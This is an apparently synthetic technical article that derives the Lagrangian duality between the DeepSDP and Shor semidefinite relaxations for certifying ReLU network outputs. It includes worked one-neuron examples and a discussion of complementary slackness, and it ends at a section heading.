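# Lagrangian duality between DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation in ReLU network verification

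## The verification problem and its two semidefinite programs

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. A proof is needed because testing can find violations of these limits but cannot rule them out. The best-known use is with image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the label the network assigns.

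DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation are two ways to produce these proofs for networks that use the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Both are semidefinite programs, which have a linear objective, linear constraints, and the requirement that some matrix be positive semidefinite, the matrix counterpart of a number being nonnegative. Each program yields an upper bound on the network's output. The unknown in the Shor relaxation is a large matrix that stands in for products of the network's internal values, while the unknowns in DeepSDP are weights, called multipliers, on facts about the network. Both programs can use the same facts. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) treats DeepSDP as the dual of the Shor relaxation.

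### The question to answer

A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input vector x through L hidden layers in turn. With x⁰ standing for the input,

> xᵏ⁺¹ = max(0, Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) for k = 0, …, L − 1, and f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ.

Training fixes the weight matrices Wᵏ and the bias vectors bᵏ, so a verifier treats them as known. The maximum acts on each entry separately, and each entry of a hidden layer is one neuron. We number the hidden neurons from 1 to n across all the layers. Neuron i has pre-activation zᵢ, which is the input to the maximum, and output yᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). Each zᵢ is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the values in the previous layer.

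The allowed inputs form a set X. Most often X is a box, lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each of the n₀ input coordinates. For example, if each pixel of an image a may change by at most ε, then lⱼ = aⱼ − ε and uⱼ = aⱼ + ε. X can also be a ball, the set of all x within Euclidean distance ε of a, or a polytope, the set of solutions to linear inequalities Hx ≤ h.

The verification question is then whether c·f(x) ≤ d for every x in X, where the vector c defines the quantity to measure and the number d is its limit. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses a c with +1 at a wrong class and −1 at the right one, so c·f(x) is the wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If this difference is negative throughout X, no allowed change to the image can make the network choose that wrong class. If the safe outputs form a region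 with several flat sides, each side needs its own c.

The question can be answered by maximising c·f(x) over X, but an upper bound on the maximum is enough to prove safety if it is no larger than d. A bound above d is inconclusive because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be loose (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020, *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*).

### Why the exact problem is hard

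Without the ReLUs, the output would be an affine function of the input, and the problem would reduce to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes. Each ReLU is either active, with y = z, or inactive, with y = 0. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is affine again, and a linear program finds the best input in a box or polytope that produces that pattern of states. But n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns to consider, more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons, although many may not occur for any input.

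This probably can't be avoided in general, because deciding whether some allowed input breaks the limit is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the result to the paper on the verifier Reluplex, whose proof encodes the logic problem 3-SAT as a network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the problem is no harder than NP-complete because one can guess the state of each ReLU and check the guess with a linear program. The verifier must decide the complement, whether every allowed input respects the limit, which is therefore coNP-complete.

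Verification is hard even for small networks. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves NP-hardness for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for networks with one input and at most four neurons per layer, it is coNP-complete to decide whether the output stays at or above ½ for every input between 0 and 1.

The effect also shows up in running times. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) reports tests of mixed-integer programming, an exact method, on random networks with ten inputs. It took 0.04 seconds on average with one hidden layer and about 26 seconds with two. The paper lists no exact results for three or more layers.

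Complete verifiers always return the right answer but take exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers, such as DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation, solve an easier problem and sometimes reach no verdict.

### Writing the network as quadratic constraints

Both programs start by removing the maximum from the description of the network. For a single neuron, y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

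> y(z − y) = 0, y ≥ z and y ≥ 0.

The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 are equivalent to the ReLU y = max(0, z). If z = 3, the equation allows y = 0 or y = 3, and y ≥ z rules out 0, so y = 3. If z = −2, the equation allows y = 0 or y = −2, and y ≥ 0 rules out −2, so y = 0. These are called the global ReLU constraints because they hold for every z, whatever the input set.

A box side becomes quadratic too:

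> (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Both factors are nonnegative when lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ. Otherwise exactly one is negative, since xⱼ cannot be both below lⱼ and above uⱼ. For a ball, the constraint is ε² − ‖x − a‖² ≥ 0. The inequalities of a polytope are linear and can stay as they are, but Fazlyab and colleagues multiply them in pairs, since the product of two nonnegative slacks is nonnegative. The products can admit points outside the polytope. For example, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 imply x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which the point (1, 1) also satisfies.

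For a box, the pieces fit together as follows:

> maximise c·f(x)
>
> subject to (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0 for each input j,
>
> yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, yᵢ ≥ zᵢ and yᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden neuron i.

Here zᵢ is shorthand for its affine formula, and f(x) is an affine function of the last hidden layer. This problem is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP). Its maximum equals the largest value of c·f(x), because nothing has been approximated yet. The equation yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 makes the problem nonconvex, because its solutions form two crossing lines and a point halfway between two solutions is usually not a solution. The standard efficient methods therefore do not apply.

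### Lifting and the Shor relaxation

Collect the constant 1, the inputs and the hidden neurons' values into one long vector v = (1, x, y). Every expression in the QCQP is a sum of products of two entries of v. The leading 1 takes care of linear terms, since yᵢ = 1·yᵢ. Each expression therefore has the form vᵀAv for some symmetric matrix A, which depends only on known numbers:

| Expression | Its matrix | Value when the network runs on an allowed input |
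|---|---|---|
| (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) | Bⱼ | ≥ 0 |
| yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) | Rᵢ | = 0 |
| yᵢ − zᵢ | Sᵢ | ≥ 0 |
| yᵢ | Tᵢ | ≥ 0 |
| c·f(x) | C | the quantity to bound |

The next step, called lifting, introduces the matrix G = vvᵀ, which contains all products of two entries of v. For one input and one neuron, its rows are (1, x, y), (x, x², xy) and (y, xy, y²). Let ⟨A, G⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries of A and G. Then vᵀAv = ⟨A, G⟩, which is linear in G. For example, if the neuron's pre-activation is x, the quadratic equation y(x − y) = 0 becomes the linear condition that the entries of G for xy and y² are equal.

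The remaining difficulty is to say which matrices G have the form vvᵀ. This is where positive semidefinite matrices come in. Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, list three equivalent definitions for a symmetric matrix M: all its eigenvalues are nonnegative; tᵀMt ≥ 0 for every vector t; or M = KKᵀ for some matrix K. A matrix G equals vvᵀ for some v beginning with 1 exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite, and it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Of these conditions only the rank condition is nonconvex. The Shor relaxation drops it:

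> maximise ⟨C, G⟩
>
> subject to ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩ ≥ 0 for each input j,
>
> ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ = 0, ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩ ≥ 0 for each hidden neuron i,
>
> G₁₁ = 1 and G positive semidefinite.

For every allowed input x, its matrix G = vvᵀ is still feasible and has objective value c·f(x). The maximum over the larger set of matrices is therefore an upper bound on c·f(x) over all allowed inputs.

The enlarged set includes averages of the matrices vvᵀ from different inputs. For the network f(x) = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, the input 1 gives v = (1, 1, 1), and the input −1 gives v = (1, −1, 0). Averaging the two matrices vvᵀ gives a G with rows (1, 0, ½), (0, 1, ½) and (½, ½, ½). This G meets every constraint of the relaxation, but its first row pairs x = 0 with y = ½, while the network returns 0 at that input. The entries of G are second moments, which are averages of products over a random choice of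 input. Such averages can't raise the bound above the true maximum, because an average output never exceeds the largest one. The relaxation also admits matrices that are not averages over actual inputs, and only those can push the bound above the true maximum.

Lifting is also the reason to write the box constraint as a quadratic. In this form, it requires the entry of G for xⱼ² to be at most (lⱼ + uⱼ)xⱼ − lⱼuⱼ, with xⱼ read from the first row. The linear inequalities lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ would not bound that entry from above. Raghunathan and colleagues show geometrically that keeping these squared entries small keeps the bound tight.

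The scheme works for any QCQP, and Wang and colleagues trace it to a 1987 paper by N. Z. Shor on quadratic optimisation. Raghunathan and colleagues applied it to ReLU networks with any number of layers; their earlier semidefinite method had covered only one hidden layer. They tested it on a network with three hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The semidefinite bound, using precomputed bounds on the hidden neurons, failed to certify 18% of 1,000 test images, while a linear programming relaxation certified none of them.

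### The S-procedure and DeepSDP

DeepSDP obtains its bound from an algebraic proof. The tool is the S-procedure, a way of deriving one quadratic inequality from others by a weighted sum. Suppose the quadratic expressions q₁, …, qₘ are nonnegative on the points of interest, and the goal is to show that another quadratic expression p is nonnegative there too. It is enough to find weights τ₁, …, τₘ ≥ 0 for which

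> p − τ₁q₁ − … − τₘqₘ

is nonnegative everywhere. At a point of interest, p is then at least as large as a sum of nonnegative terms. If some qₖ equals zero on the points of interest, its weight may have either sign. The method works in one direction only: with several constraints, p can be nonnegative on all the points of interest even though no suitable weights exist.

The S-procedure is practical because a computer can search for the weights. A quadratic expression vᵀMv is nonnegative for every v exactly when M is positive semidefinite, and here M is affine in the weights. Requiring M to be positive semidefinite is therefore a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which semidefinite programming solvers are built to handle. The S-procedure comes from control theory, where engineers use quadratic inequalities to describe the nonlinear or uncertain parts of a system. Fazlyab and colleagues cite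 V. Yakubovich's work on nonlinear control for it.

Their step was to treat each ReLU as such a part. They discard the activation function and keep only the quadratic constraints that it obeys, so that whatever they prove from the constraints holds for the real network too. In the present setting p is d − c·f(x), and the multipliers are γⱼ ≥ 0 for each box constraint, νᵢ ≥ 0 for yᵢ − zᵢ, ηᵢ ≥ 0 for yᵢ, and λᵢ of either sign for the equation yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) = 0. The weighted matrices fall into three blocks:

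The input block is M_in = Σⱼ γⱼBⱼ, and the network block is M_mid = Σᵢ (λᵢRᵢ + νᵢSᵢ + ηᵢTᵢ). The output block is M_out = C − dE, where E has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere.

DeepSDP is then the program

> minimise d
>
> subject to −(M_in + M_mid + M_out) positive semidefinite, with all γⱼ, νᵢ, ηᵢ ≥ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues write an equivalent LMI with the opposite sign, requiring the sum of the blocks to be negative semidefinite, and with matrices that are twice as large. They first fix d and test whether suitable multipliers exist, then let d vary to find the smallest limit that the test can certify. They also allow constraints that couple pairs of neurons.

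To see why a feasible d is a valid bound, run the network on any allowed input and insert the resulting v into the LMI. This gives

> d − c·f(x) ≥ Σⱼ γⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) + Σᵢ [λᵢyᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) + νᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) + ηᵢyᵢ].

The λ terms vanish because the network obeys the ReLU equation, and everything else on the right is nonnegative, so c·f(x) ≤ d. The same argument covers other input sets if we change the input block. For a ball, one multiplier μ ≥ 0 on ε² − ‖x − a‖² replaces all the γⱼ.

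The small network f(x) = max(0, x) on the interval from −1 to 1 shows what such a proof looks like. Choose d = 1, γ = ½, λ = 1 and ν = η = 0. The matrix in the LMI then has rows (½, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1), and its quadratic expression is ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)², which is never negative. Written out in full, the proof is the identity

> 1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + y(x − y) + ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)².

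The first term on the right is nonnegative for every allowed x, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the other two are squares, so y ≤ 1. The input x = 1 gives an output of 1, so no choice of multipliers could certify a smaller d.

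## How the multipliers turn one program into the other

The Shor relaxation was derived by lifting and DeepSDP by the S-procedure, and neither derivation relied on the other. They are linked by Lagrangian duality, which replaces the constraints of an optimisation problem with weighted terms in its objective. Taking the dual of the QCQP gives DeepSDP, and taking the dual of DeepSDP gives the Shor relaxation.

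### From the constraints to the LMI

Take the QCQP for a box, multiply the expression in each constraint by its own multiplier, and add the results to the objective. The sum is the Lagrangian:

> L(x, y) = c·f + Σⱼ γⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) + Σᵢ [λᵢyᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) + νᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) + ηᵢyᵢ]

The multipliers keep the signs they have in DeepSDP, where only λᵢ may be negative. We compute c·f from the last hidden layer's entries in y. The vectors x and y are now unconstrained, so x may lie outside the box and y may differ from what the network would compute from x.

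Wherever the constraints hold, L is at least c·f, so the maximum of L over all x and y is at least the true maximum of the network's output. Each choice of multipliers with the right signs therefore gives an upper bound on that output. Many of these bounds are useless. For example, if every multiplier is zero, L is just c·f, which usually grows without limit when y is free. The Lagrangian dual of the QCQP is the problem of finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound.

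A number d is an upper bound on L exactly when d − L(x, y) ≥ 0 for every x and y. This is the S-procedure's condition for d − c·f again. In matrix form, with v = (1, x, y),

> d − L(x, y) = vᵀMv, where M = dE − C − Σⱼ γⱼBⱼ − Σᵢ (λᵢRᵢ + νᵢSᵢ + ηᵢTᵢ).

We will call M the slack matrix. It equals −(M_in + M_mid + M_out), the matrix that DeepSDP requires to be positive semidefinite.

The number d bounds the Lagrangian exactly when vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v that begins with 1. This is equivalent to M being positive semidefinite, which means that wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w. If w begins with a nonzero number t, then w/t begins with 1, and wᵀMw is t² times the value at w/t, which is nonnegative. If w begins with 0, replacing that 0 with any s ≠ 0 gives a nonnegative value, so by continuity the value at s = 0 is nonnegative too. The search for the lowest d that bounds the Lagrangian is therefore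 DeepSDP.

For the network f(x) = max(0, x) with x between l and u, collecting terms gives this slack matrix:

| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d + γlu | ½(ν − γ(l + u)) | −½(1 + ν + η) |
| x | ½(ν − γ(l + u)) | γ | −½λ |
| y | −½(1 + ν + η) | −½λ | λ |

Azuma and colleagues write the same matrix for a single neuron, but they double every entry and reverse the sign of d because they minimise. Fazlyab and colleagues also double everything, including d, so the multipliers in their LMI have the same values as here.

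Deeper networks have a larger matrix with the same pattern. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, give its blocks for any number of layers. In the present notation, the block for hidden layer k is diagonal, with that layer's λᵢ as its entries. The block linking layer k to layer k + 1 is −½(Wᵏ)ᵀ times the diagonal matrix of layer k + 1's λᵢ. Layers that are not neighbours have a zero block between them, because no constraint multiplies their values together. The multipliers νᵢ and ηᵢ appear only in the first row and column, because their constraints are linear. The input block is also diagonal, with entries γⱼ for a box or μ repeated for a ball.

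### From the LMI back to the lifted matrix

DeepSDP is a constrained optimisation problem, so it too has a Lagrangian dual. Its constraint requires a matrix to be positive semidefinite, so its multiplier is also a matrix. This multiplier, G, must be positive semidefinite, just as the multiplier for an ordinary inequality must be a nonnegative number.

To see why, write G = KKᵀ and let k₁, k₂, … be the columns of K. Then

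> ⟨M, G⟩ = k₁ᵀMk₁ + k₂ᵀMk₂ + …

M is positive semidefinite exactly when ⟨M, G⟩ ≥ 0 for every positive semidefinite G. Any such G is a sum of matrices of the form wwᵀ, so ⟨M, G⟩ is a sum of terms wᵀMw, which are all nonnegative if M is positive semidefinite. If M is not, some vector w has wᵀMw < 0, and taking G = s·wwᵀ with s > 0 gives ⟨M, G⟩ = s·wᵀMw, which decreases without bound as s grows.

DeepSDP minimises d, so its Lagrangian subtracts the weighted constraint: d − ⟨M, G⟩. Substituting the formula for M and grouping the terms by multiplier gives

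> d − ⟨M, G⟩ = ⟨C, G⟩ + d(1 − G₁₁) + Σⱼ γⱼ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩ + Σᵢ [λᵢ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ + νᵢ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩ + ηᵢ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩].

For a fixed G, the minimum over d and the multipliers is finite only if G₁₁ = 1, because d can take any value and would otherwise push the expression to minus infinity. Each λᵢ is also free, so ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ must be 0. The multipliers γⱼ, νᵢ and ηᵢ cannot be negative, so they require only that ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩, ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩ and ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩ be at least 0. When G meets all these conditions, setting γⱼ, νᵢ and ηᵢ to zero gives the minimum, ⟨C, G⟩.

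The dual of DeepSDP maximises this minimum over G. This is the Shor relaxation, which maximises ⟨C, G⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices G with G₁₁ = 1 that satisfy the lifted constraints.

Each constraint can now be paired with its multiplier:

| Constraint in the QCQP | Multiplier | Place in the LMI | Condition on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0 | γⱼ ≥ 0 | γⱼBⱼ in M_in | ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩ ≥ 0 |
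| yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 | λᵢ, either sign | λᵢRᵢ in M_mid | ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ = 0 |
| yᵢ ≥ zᵢ | νᵢ ≥ 0 | νᵢSᵢ in M_mid | ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩ ≥ 0 |
| yᵢ ≥ 0 | ηᵢ ≥ 0 | ηᵢTᵢ in M_mid | ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩ ≥ 0 |
| the first entry of v is 1 | d, either sign | −dE in M_out | G₁₁ = 1 |

The last row shows that the bound d is also a multiplier, for the condition that fixes the top-left entry of G. The objective matrix C is the only other part of M_out, and it has no multiplier.

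In the one-neuron matrix above, the multiplier γ appears in four of the nine entries: the corner, the diagonal entry for x, and the two matching entries that link 1 and x. Multiplying these by the corresponding entries of G and adding the products gives γ(lu − (l + u)x + E[x²]), where E[x²] denotes the entry of G in the place of x². Requiring the expression in parentheses to be at most zero gives the lifted box constraint. The terms with λ add up to λ(E[y²] − E[xy]), and setting the expression in parentheses to zero gives the lifted ReLU equation.

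The derivation holds for any constraints that are linear or quadratic in x and y, whatever property of the network they encode. Each constraint added to the QCQP adds one condition on G in the Shor relaxation and one weighted matrix to the LMI in DeepSDP.

The derivation also works in the opposite order, starting from the Shor relaxation. We attach the same multipliers to its constraints, with d as the multiplier for G₁₁ = 1. The Lagrangian is again d − ⟨M, G⟩, but now we maximise it over positive semidefinite G. If M is positive semidefinite, the maximum is d, attained at G = 0. Otherwise, the Lagrangian tends to infinity along the earlier matrices s·wwᵀ as s grows. Minimising this maximum over the multipliers gives DeepSDP again.

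The QCQP and the Shor relaxation have the same Lagrangian dual, although the first is nonconvex and the second is convex. Dropping the rank-one condition doesn't change the dual because the matrices s·wwᵀ, which rule out every unsuitable M, already have rank one. Restoring the condition would therefore leave the LMI the same. Chiu and Zhang use this fact for a family of intermediate problems in which G has rank at most r. The family runs from the exact problem at r = 1 to the Shor relaxation at the largest possible r, and all its members have the same Lagrangian dual. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe Shor's relaxation as having a primal form that lifts the variables and a dual form that uses the Lagrangian.

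### The order of the three values

Duality gives a guaranteed order between the two bounds. Take any G that is feasible for the Shor relaxation and any d and multipliers that are feasible for DeepSDP. Because G₁₁ = 1 and ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ = 0, two groups of terms drop out of the formula for d − ⟨M, G⟩, and rearranging what remains gives

> d − ⟨C, G⟩ = ⟨M, G⟩ + Σⱼ γⱼ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩ + Σᵢ [νᵢ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩ + ηᵢ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩].

The first term on the right is nonnegative because M and G are positive semidefinite. Each of the other terms is a nonnegative multiplier times a nonnegative number. So ⟨C, G⟩ ≤ d for every feasible pair. The Shor bound is the supremum of ⟨C, G⟩ over feasible G, and the DeepSDP bound is the infimum of the feasible values of d, so the Shor bound can't exceed the DeepSDP bound.

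The previous section showed that every allowed input x supplies a feasible matrix G = vvᵀ with objective value c·f(x). Putting the two facts together gives

> true maximum of c·f(x) ≤ Shor bound ≤ DeepSDP bound.

The second inequality is called weak duality. It requires no assumptions about the network or the input set, and it holds even if one program has no optimal solution. If DeepSDP has no feasible multipliers, its bound is plus infinity and the inequality still holds. However, weak duality applies only when both programs are built from the same constraints. Strong duality, meaning that the two bounds are equal, requires further conditions, which are given in the next section.

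Weak duality also gives a test for optimality. If a feasible G and feasible multipliers satisfy ⟨C, G⟩ = d, both are optimal, because no feasible G can have ⟨C, G⟩ above any feasible d. For the same reason, a feasible G with ⟨C, G⟩ above the safety limit proves that no choice of multipliers in DeepSDP can certify that limit, even if the network is safe.

### The sign of λ

The published versions of DeepSDP differ on one detail of the table, the sign of the multiplier on yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) = 0. This multiplier should be free in sign, since any multiple of zero is zero. Yet Azuma and colleagues list λ among the nonnegative multipliers, with ν and η, even though their Shor relaxation keeps the constraint as an equality. In the original paper's proof of the ReLU constraints, Fazlyab and colleagues let λᵢ be any real number and require only νᵢ and ηᵢ to be nonnegative. Chiu and Zhang also leave the multipliers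 on the ReLU equations unrestricted.

Restricting λᵢ to nonnegative values changes the primal program. A free λᵢ forces ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ to be zero, while a nonnegative λᵢ only prevents it from being negative. The restricted DeepSDP is therefore the dual of a Shor relaxation with

> yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0

in place of the equation. Some authors write the ReLU this way from the start. Wang and colleagues use the equivalent inequality yᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) ≤ 0, and Azuma and colleagues use an inequality when they write out the QCQP for a single neuron.

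When yᵢ and zᵢ are numbers, the inequality yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0 is equivalent to the equation yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, because the other two constraints, yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ zᵢ, already make the product zero or negative. After lifting, the relaxation with the inequality admits more matrices than the one with the equation. The entries of G for yᵢzᵢ and yᵢ² need not be products of the entries for yᵢ and zᵢ, so constraints on the entries for yᵢ and zᵢ don't determine the sign of the yᵢzᵢ entry minus the yᵢ² entry.

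The extra matrices do not loosen the bound when the program contains only the global ReLU constraints and constraints on the input. Suppose G satisfies the inequality version and ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ is positive for some neuron i. Because zᵢ is an affine function of the previous layer, yᵢzᵢ corresponds to a weighted sum of entries of G, and ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩ is that sum minus the diagonal entry for yᵢ². Raising this diagonal entry by ⟨Rᵢ, G⟩, with the rest of G unchanged, therefore makes the equation hold for neuron i.

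The new matrix is still feasible. Raising a diagonal entry adds a nonnegative multiple of a square to wᵀGw, so G stays positive semidefinite. The linear constraints and the objective involve only the first row of G, and the input constraints involve only 1 and the inputs. The ReLU equations of later neurons may contain yᵢ multiplied by another neuron's value, but never yᵢ multiplied by itself. So no other condition in the program contains the raised entry. Repeating the step for each neuron gives a matrix that satisfies all the equations and has the same objective value. The two versions of the Shor relaxation therefore have the same bound.

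The dual gives a shorter proof that requiring λᵢ ≥ 0 doesn't change DeepSDP's feasible set. The slack matrix must be positive semidefinite, so its diagonal entries can't be negative. The diagonal entry for yᵢ² is λᵢ, so every feasible solution already has λᵢ ≥ 0.

Both proofs require that the entry for yᵢ² appear nowhere else, but in practice it often does. For example, if a verifier has activation bounds p ≤ yᵢ ≤ q, it can add the constraint (yᵢ − p)(q − yᵢ) ≥ 0, which sets an upper limit on the entry for yᵢ². Repeated-nonlinearity constraints also contain these squares, and a larger entry makes them harder to satisfy too. Raising the entry to satisfy one constraint can therefore violate another.

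For example, take y = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1, and add the activation bound y(1 − y) ≥ 0, which requires E[y²] ≤ y. The matrix G with x = 0, y = ¼, E[x²] = 1, E[xy] = ⅜ and E[y²] = ¼ is positive semidefinite and meets the inequality version of every constraint. Raising E[y²] to ⅜ would satisfy the ReLU equation, but the activation bound caps it at ¼. With a single neuron, lowering E[xy] to ¼ satisfies the equation instead. In a larger network, changing this off-diagonal entry may break another constraint or leave G no longer positive semidefinite.

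In the dual, an activation bound with multiplier δᵢ ≥ 0 changes the diagonal entry to λᵢ + δᵢ. The LMI then requires only that this sum be nonnegative, so λᵢ may be negative. Requiring λᵢ ≥ 0 still gives a valid bound, because it only reduces the choice of multipliers, but the bound may be higher than necessary. An implementation that includes activation bounds or repeated-nonlinearity constraints should therefore leave λ free. Azuma and colleagues prove that certain bounds equal the true value. Restricting λ to nonnegative values doesn't undermine these results, because weak duality prevents a free λ from lowering a bound below the true value.

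### One neuron worked through on both sides

Suppose we want to maximise the output of a single neuron, f(x) = max(0, x), for x between −1 and 0. The output is 0 at every allowed input, so the true maximum is 0. With only the global ReLU constraints and the box constraint, DeepSDP and the Shor relaxation both return ⅛.

Begin with DeepSDP. The box constraint is (x + 1)(−x) ≥ 0. Choose γ = ½ and ν = η = 0, and leave λ open for the moment. Completing the square gives

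> d − L(x, y) = λ(y − ½x − 1/(2λ))² + (½ − ¼λ)x² + d − 1/(4λ).

If λ is positive and at most 2, neither square has a negative coefficient. Both squares are zero at x = 0 and y = 1/(2λ), so the lowest valid bound for this λ is d = 1/(4λ), which is ¼ when λ = 1 and ⅛ when λ = 2. Increasing λ lowers the bound only up to λ = 2. Above 2, the coefficient of x² is negative, so large values of x make the expression arbitrarily negative and no d is valid for this γ.

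At λ = 2 the proof of the bound is the identity

> ⅛ − y = ½(x + 1)(−x) + 2y(x − y) + 2(y − ½x − ¼)².

As in the earlier identity for x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is nonnegative for every allowed input, so y ≤ ⅛.

The Shor relaxation can show whether some other combination of γ, λ, ν and η proves a lower bound. It can be solved by hand using a geometric picture that Raghunathan and colleagues give for a single neuron. Because G is positive semidefinite, its entries are the dot products of three vectors: e in place of 1, p in place of x, and q in place of y. The condition G₁₁ = 1 makes e a unit vector. The numbers x and y in the first row of G are p·e and q·e, the signed lengths of the projections of p and q onto e.

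The lifted ReLU equation says that q·q = p·q, or q·(q − p) = 0. So q is perpendicular to q − p, which places q on the sphere with centre ½p and radius half the length of p. The point of that sphere furthest in the direction of e has q·e = ½x + ½|p|, where |p| is the length of p. The lifted box constraint says that |p|² ≤ −x. Together these give

> y ≤ ½(x + √(−x)).

With s = √(−x), the right-hand side is ½(s − s²), which is largest at s = ½. Its value there is ⅛, at x = −¼ and |p| = ½. The matching vector is q = ½p + ¼e, and taking dot products gives the matrix

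| G | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −¼ | ⅛ |
| x | −¼ | ¼ | 1/16 |
| y | ⅛ | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The box constraint holds because E[x²] and −x are both ¼. The ReLU equation holds because E[xy] and E[y²] are both 1/16. The linear constraints hold strictly, since y − x = ⅜ and y = ⅛.

The matrix can also be read as a matrix of second moments, the average of vvᵀ over the vectors (1, −1, −¼) with weight ¼ and (1, 0, ¼) with weight ¾. The inputs x = −1 and x = 0 are both allowed, but the network returns 0 at each, not the y = −¼ and y = ¼ in the vectors, so neither vector comes from a run of the network. The expression y(x − y) is 3/16 at the first vector and −1/16 at the second, so it is zero only in the weighted average.

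The Shor relaxation thus has a feasible matrix with value ⅛, and DeepSDP has multipliers that certify a bound of ⅛. By weak duality both are optimal, so the duality gap is zero. No other multipliers can bring the bound closer to the true optimum of 0, which leaves a relaxation gap of ⅛.

### Complementary slackness

The two optimal solutions in the example fit together closely, and the same happens whenever the two bounds are equal and both are attained. Suppose that G is optimal for the Shor relaxation, that the multipliers and d are optimal for DeepSDP, and that ⟨C, G⟩ = d. The identity behind weak duality then reads

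> 0 = ⟨M, G⟩ + Σⱼ γⱼ⟨Bⱼ, G⟩ + Σᵢ [νᵢ⟨Sᵢ, G⟩ + ηᵢ⟨Tᵢ, G⟩].

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so every term must be zero. This property, called complementary slackness, means that a constraint can have slack in G only if its multiplier is zero. In the example, γ = ½ and the box constraint holds with equality. The constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 have slack, and their multipliers ν and η are both zero.

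The first term, ⟨M, G⟩ = 0, says something stronger about the matrices. Write G = KKᵀ as before. The sum of the terms kᵀMk over the columns k of K is zero, and none of them is negative, so each is zero. Since M is positive semidefinite, M = NNᵀ for some matrix N, and kᵀMk is the squared length of Nᵀk. That length is zero, so Nᵀk = 0 and hence Mk = 0 for every column k. It follows that

> MG = 0.

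For the neuron on [−1, 0], the slack matrix has rows (⅛, ¼, −½), (¼, ½, −1) and (−½, −1, 2). All three are multiples of (1, 2, −4). To verify that MG = 0, it is enough to multiply (1, 2, −4) by each column of G:

> first column: 1 − ½ − ½ = 0
>
> second column: −¼ + ½ − ¼ = 0
>
> third column: ⅛ + ⅛ − ¼ = 0

The same fact appears in the geometric picture. The slack matrix represents the square 2(y − ½x − ¼)², and the optimal vectors satisfy the corresponding equation q − ½p − ¼e = 0.

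Because MG = 0, the ranks of M and G add up to at most their common size, which is 1 plus the number of inputs and hidden neurons. In the example, M has rank one, so G can have rank at most two, and the optimal G has rank exactly two. If the same neuron instead has x between −1 and 1, the slack matrix for its certificate y ≤ 1 corresponds to ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)² and has rank two. The only vectors it sends to zero are multiples of (1, 1, 1). Every column of an optimal G must be such a multiple, and G₁₁ = 1, so all nine entries of G equal 1. This G is vvᵀ for x = 1 and y = 1, where the network reaches its maximum output.

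## When the two bounds are equal

Weak duality guarantees only that the DeepSDP bound is at or above the Shor bound. For two dual linear programs, if one has a finite optimum, so does the other, and the values are equal. Semidefinite programs need an extra condition to guarantee this, but the condition is mild for ReLU networks. If the input set is bounded and its constraints limit the squares of the inputs, the two bounds are equal for any weights and any depth.

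### A Slater point on one side

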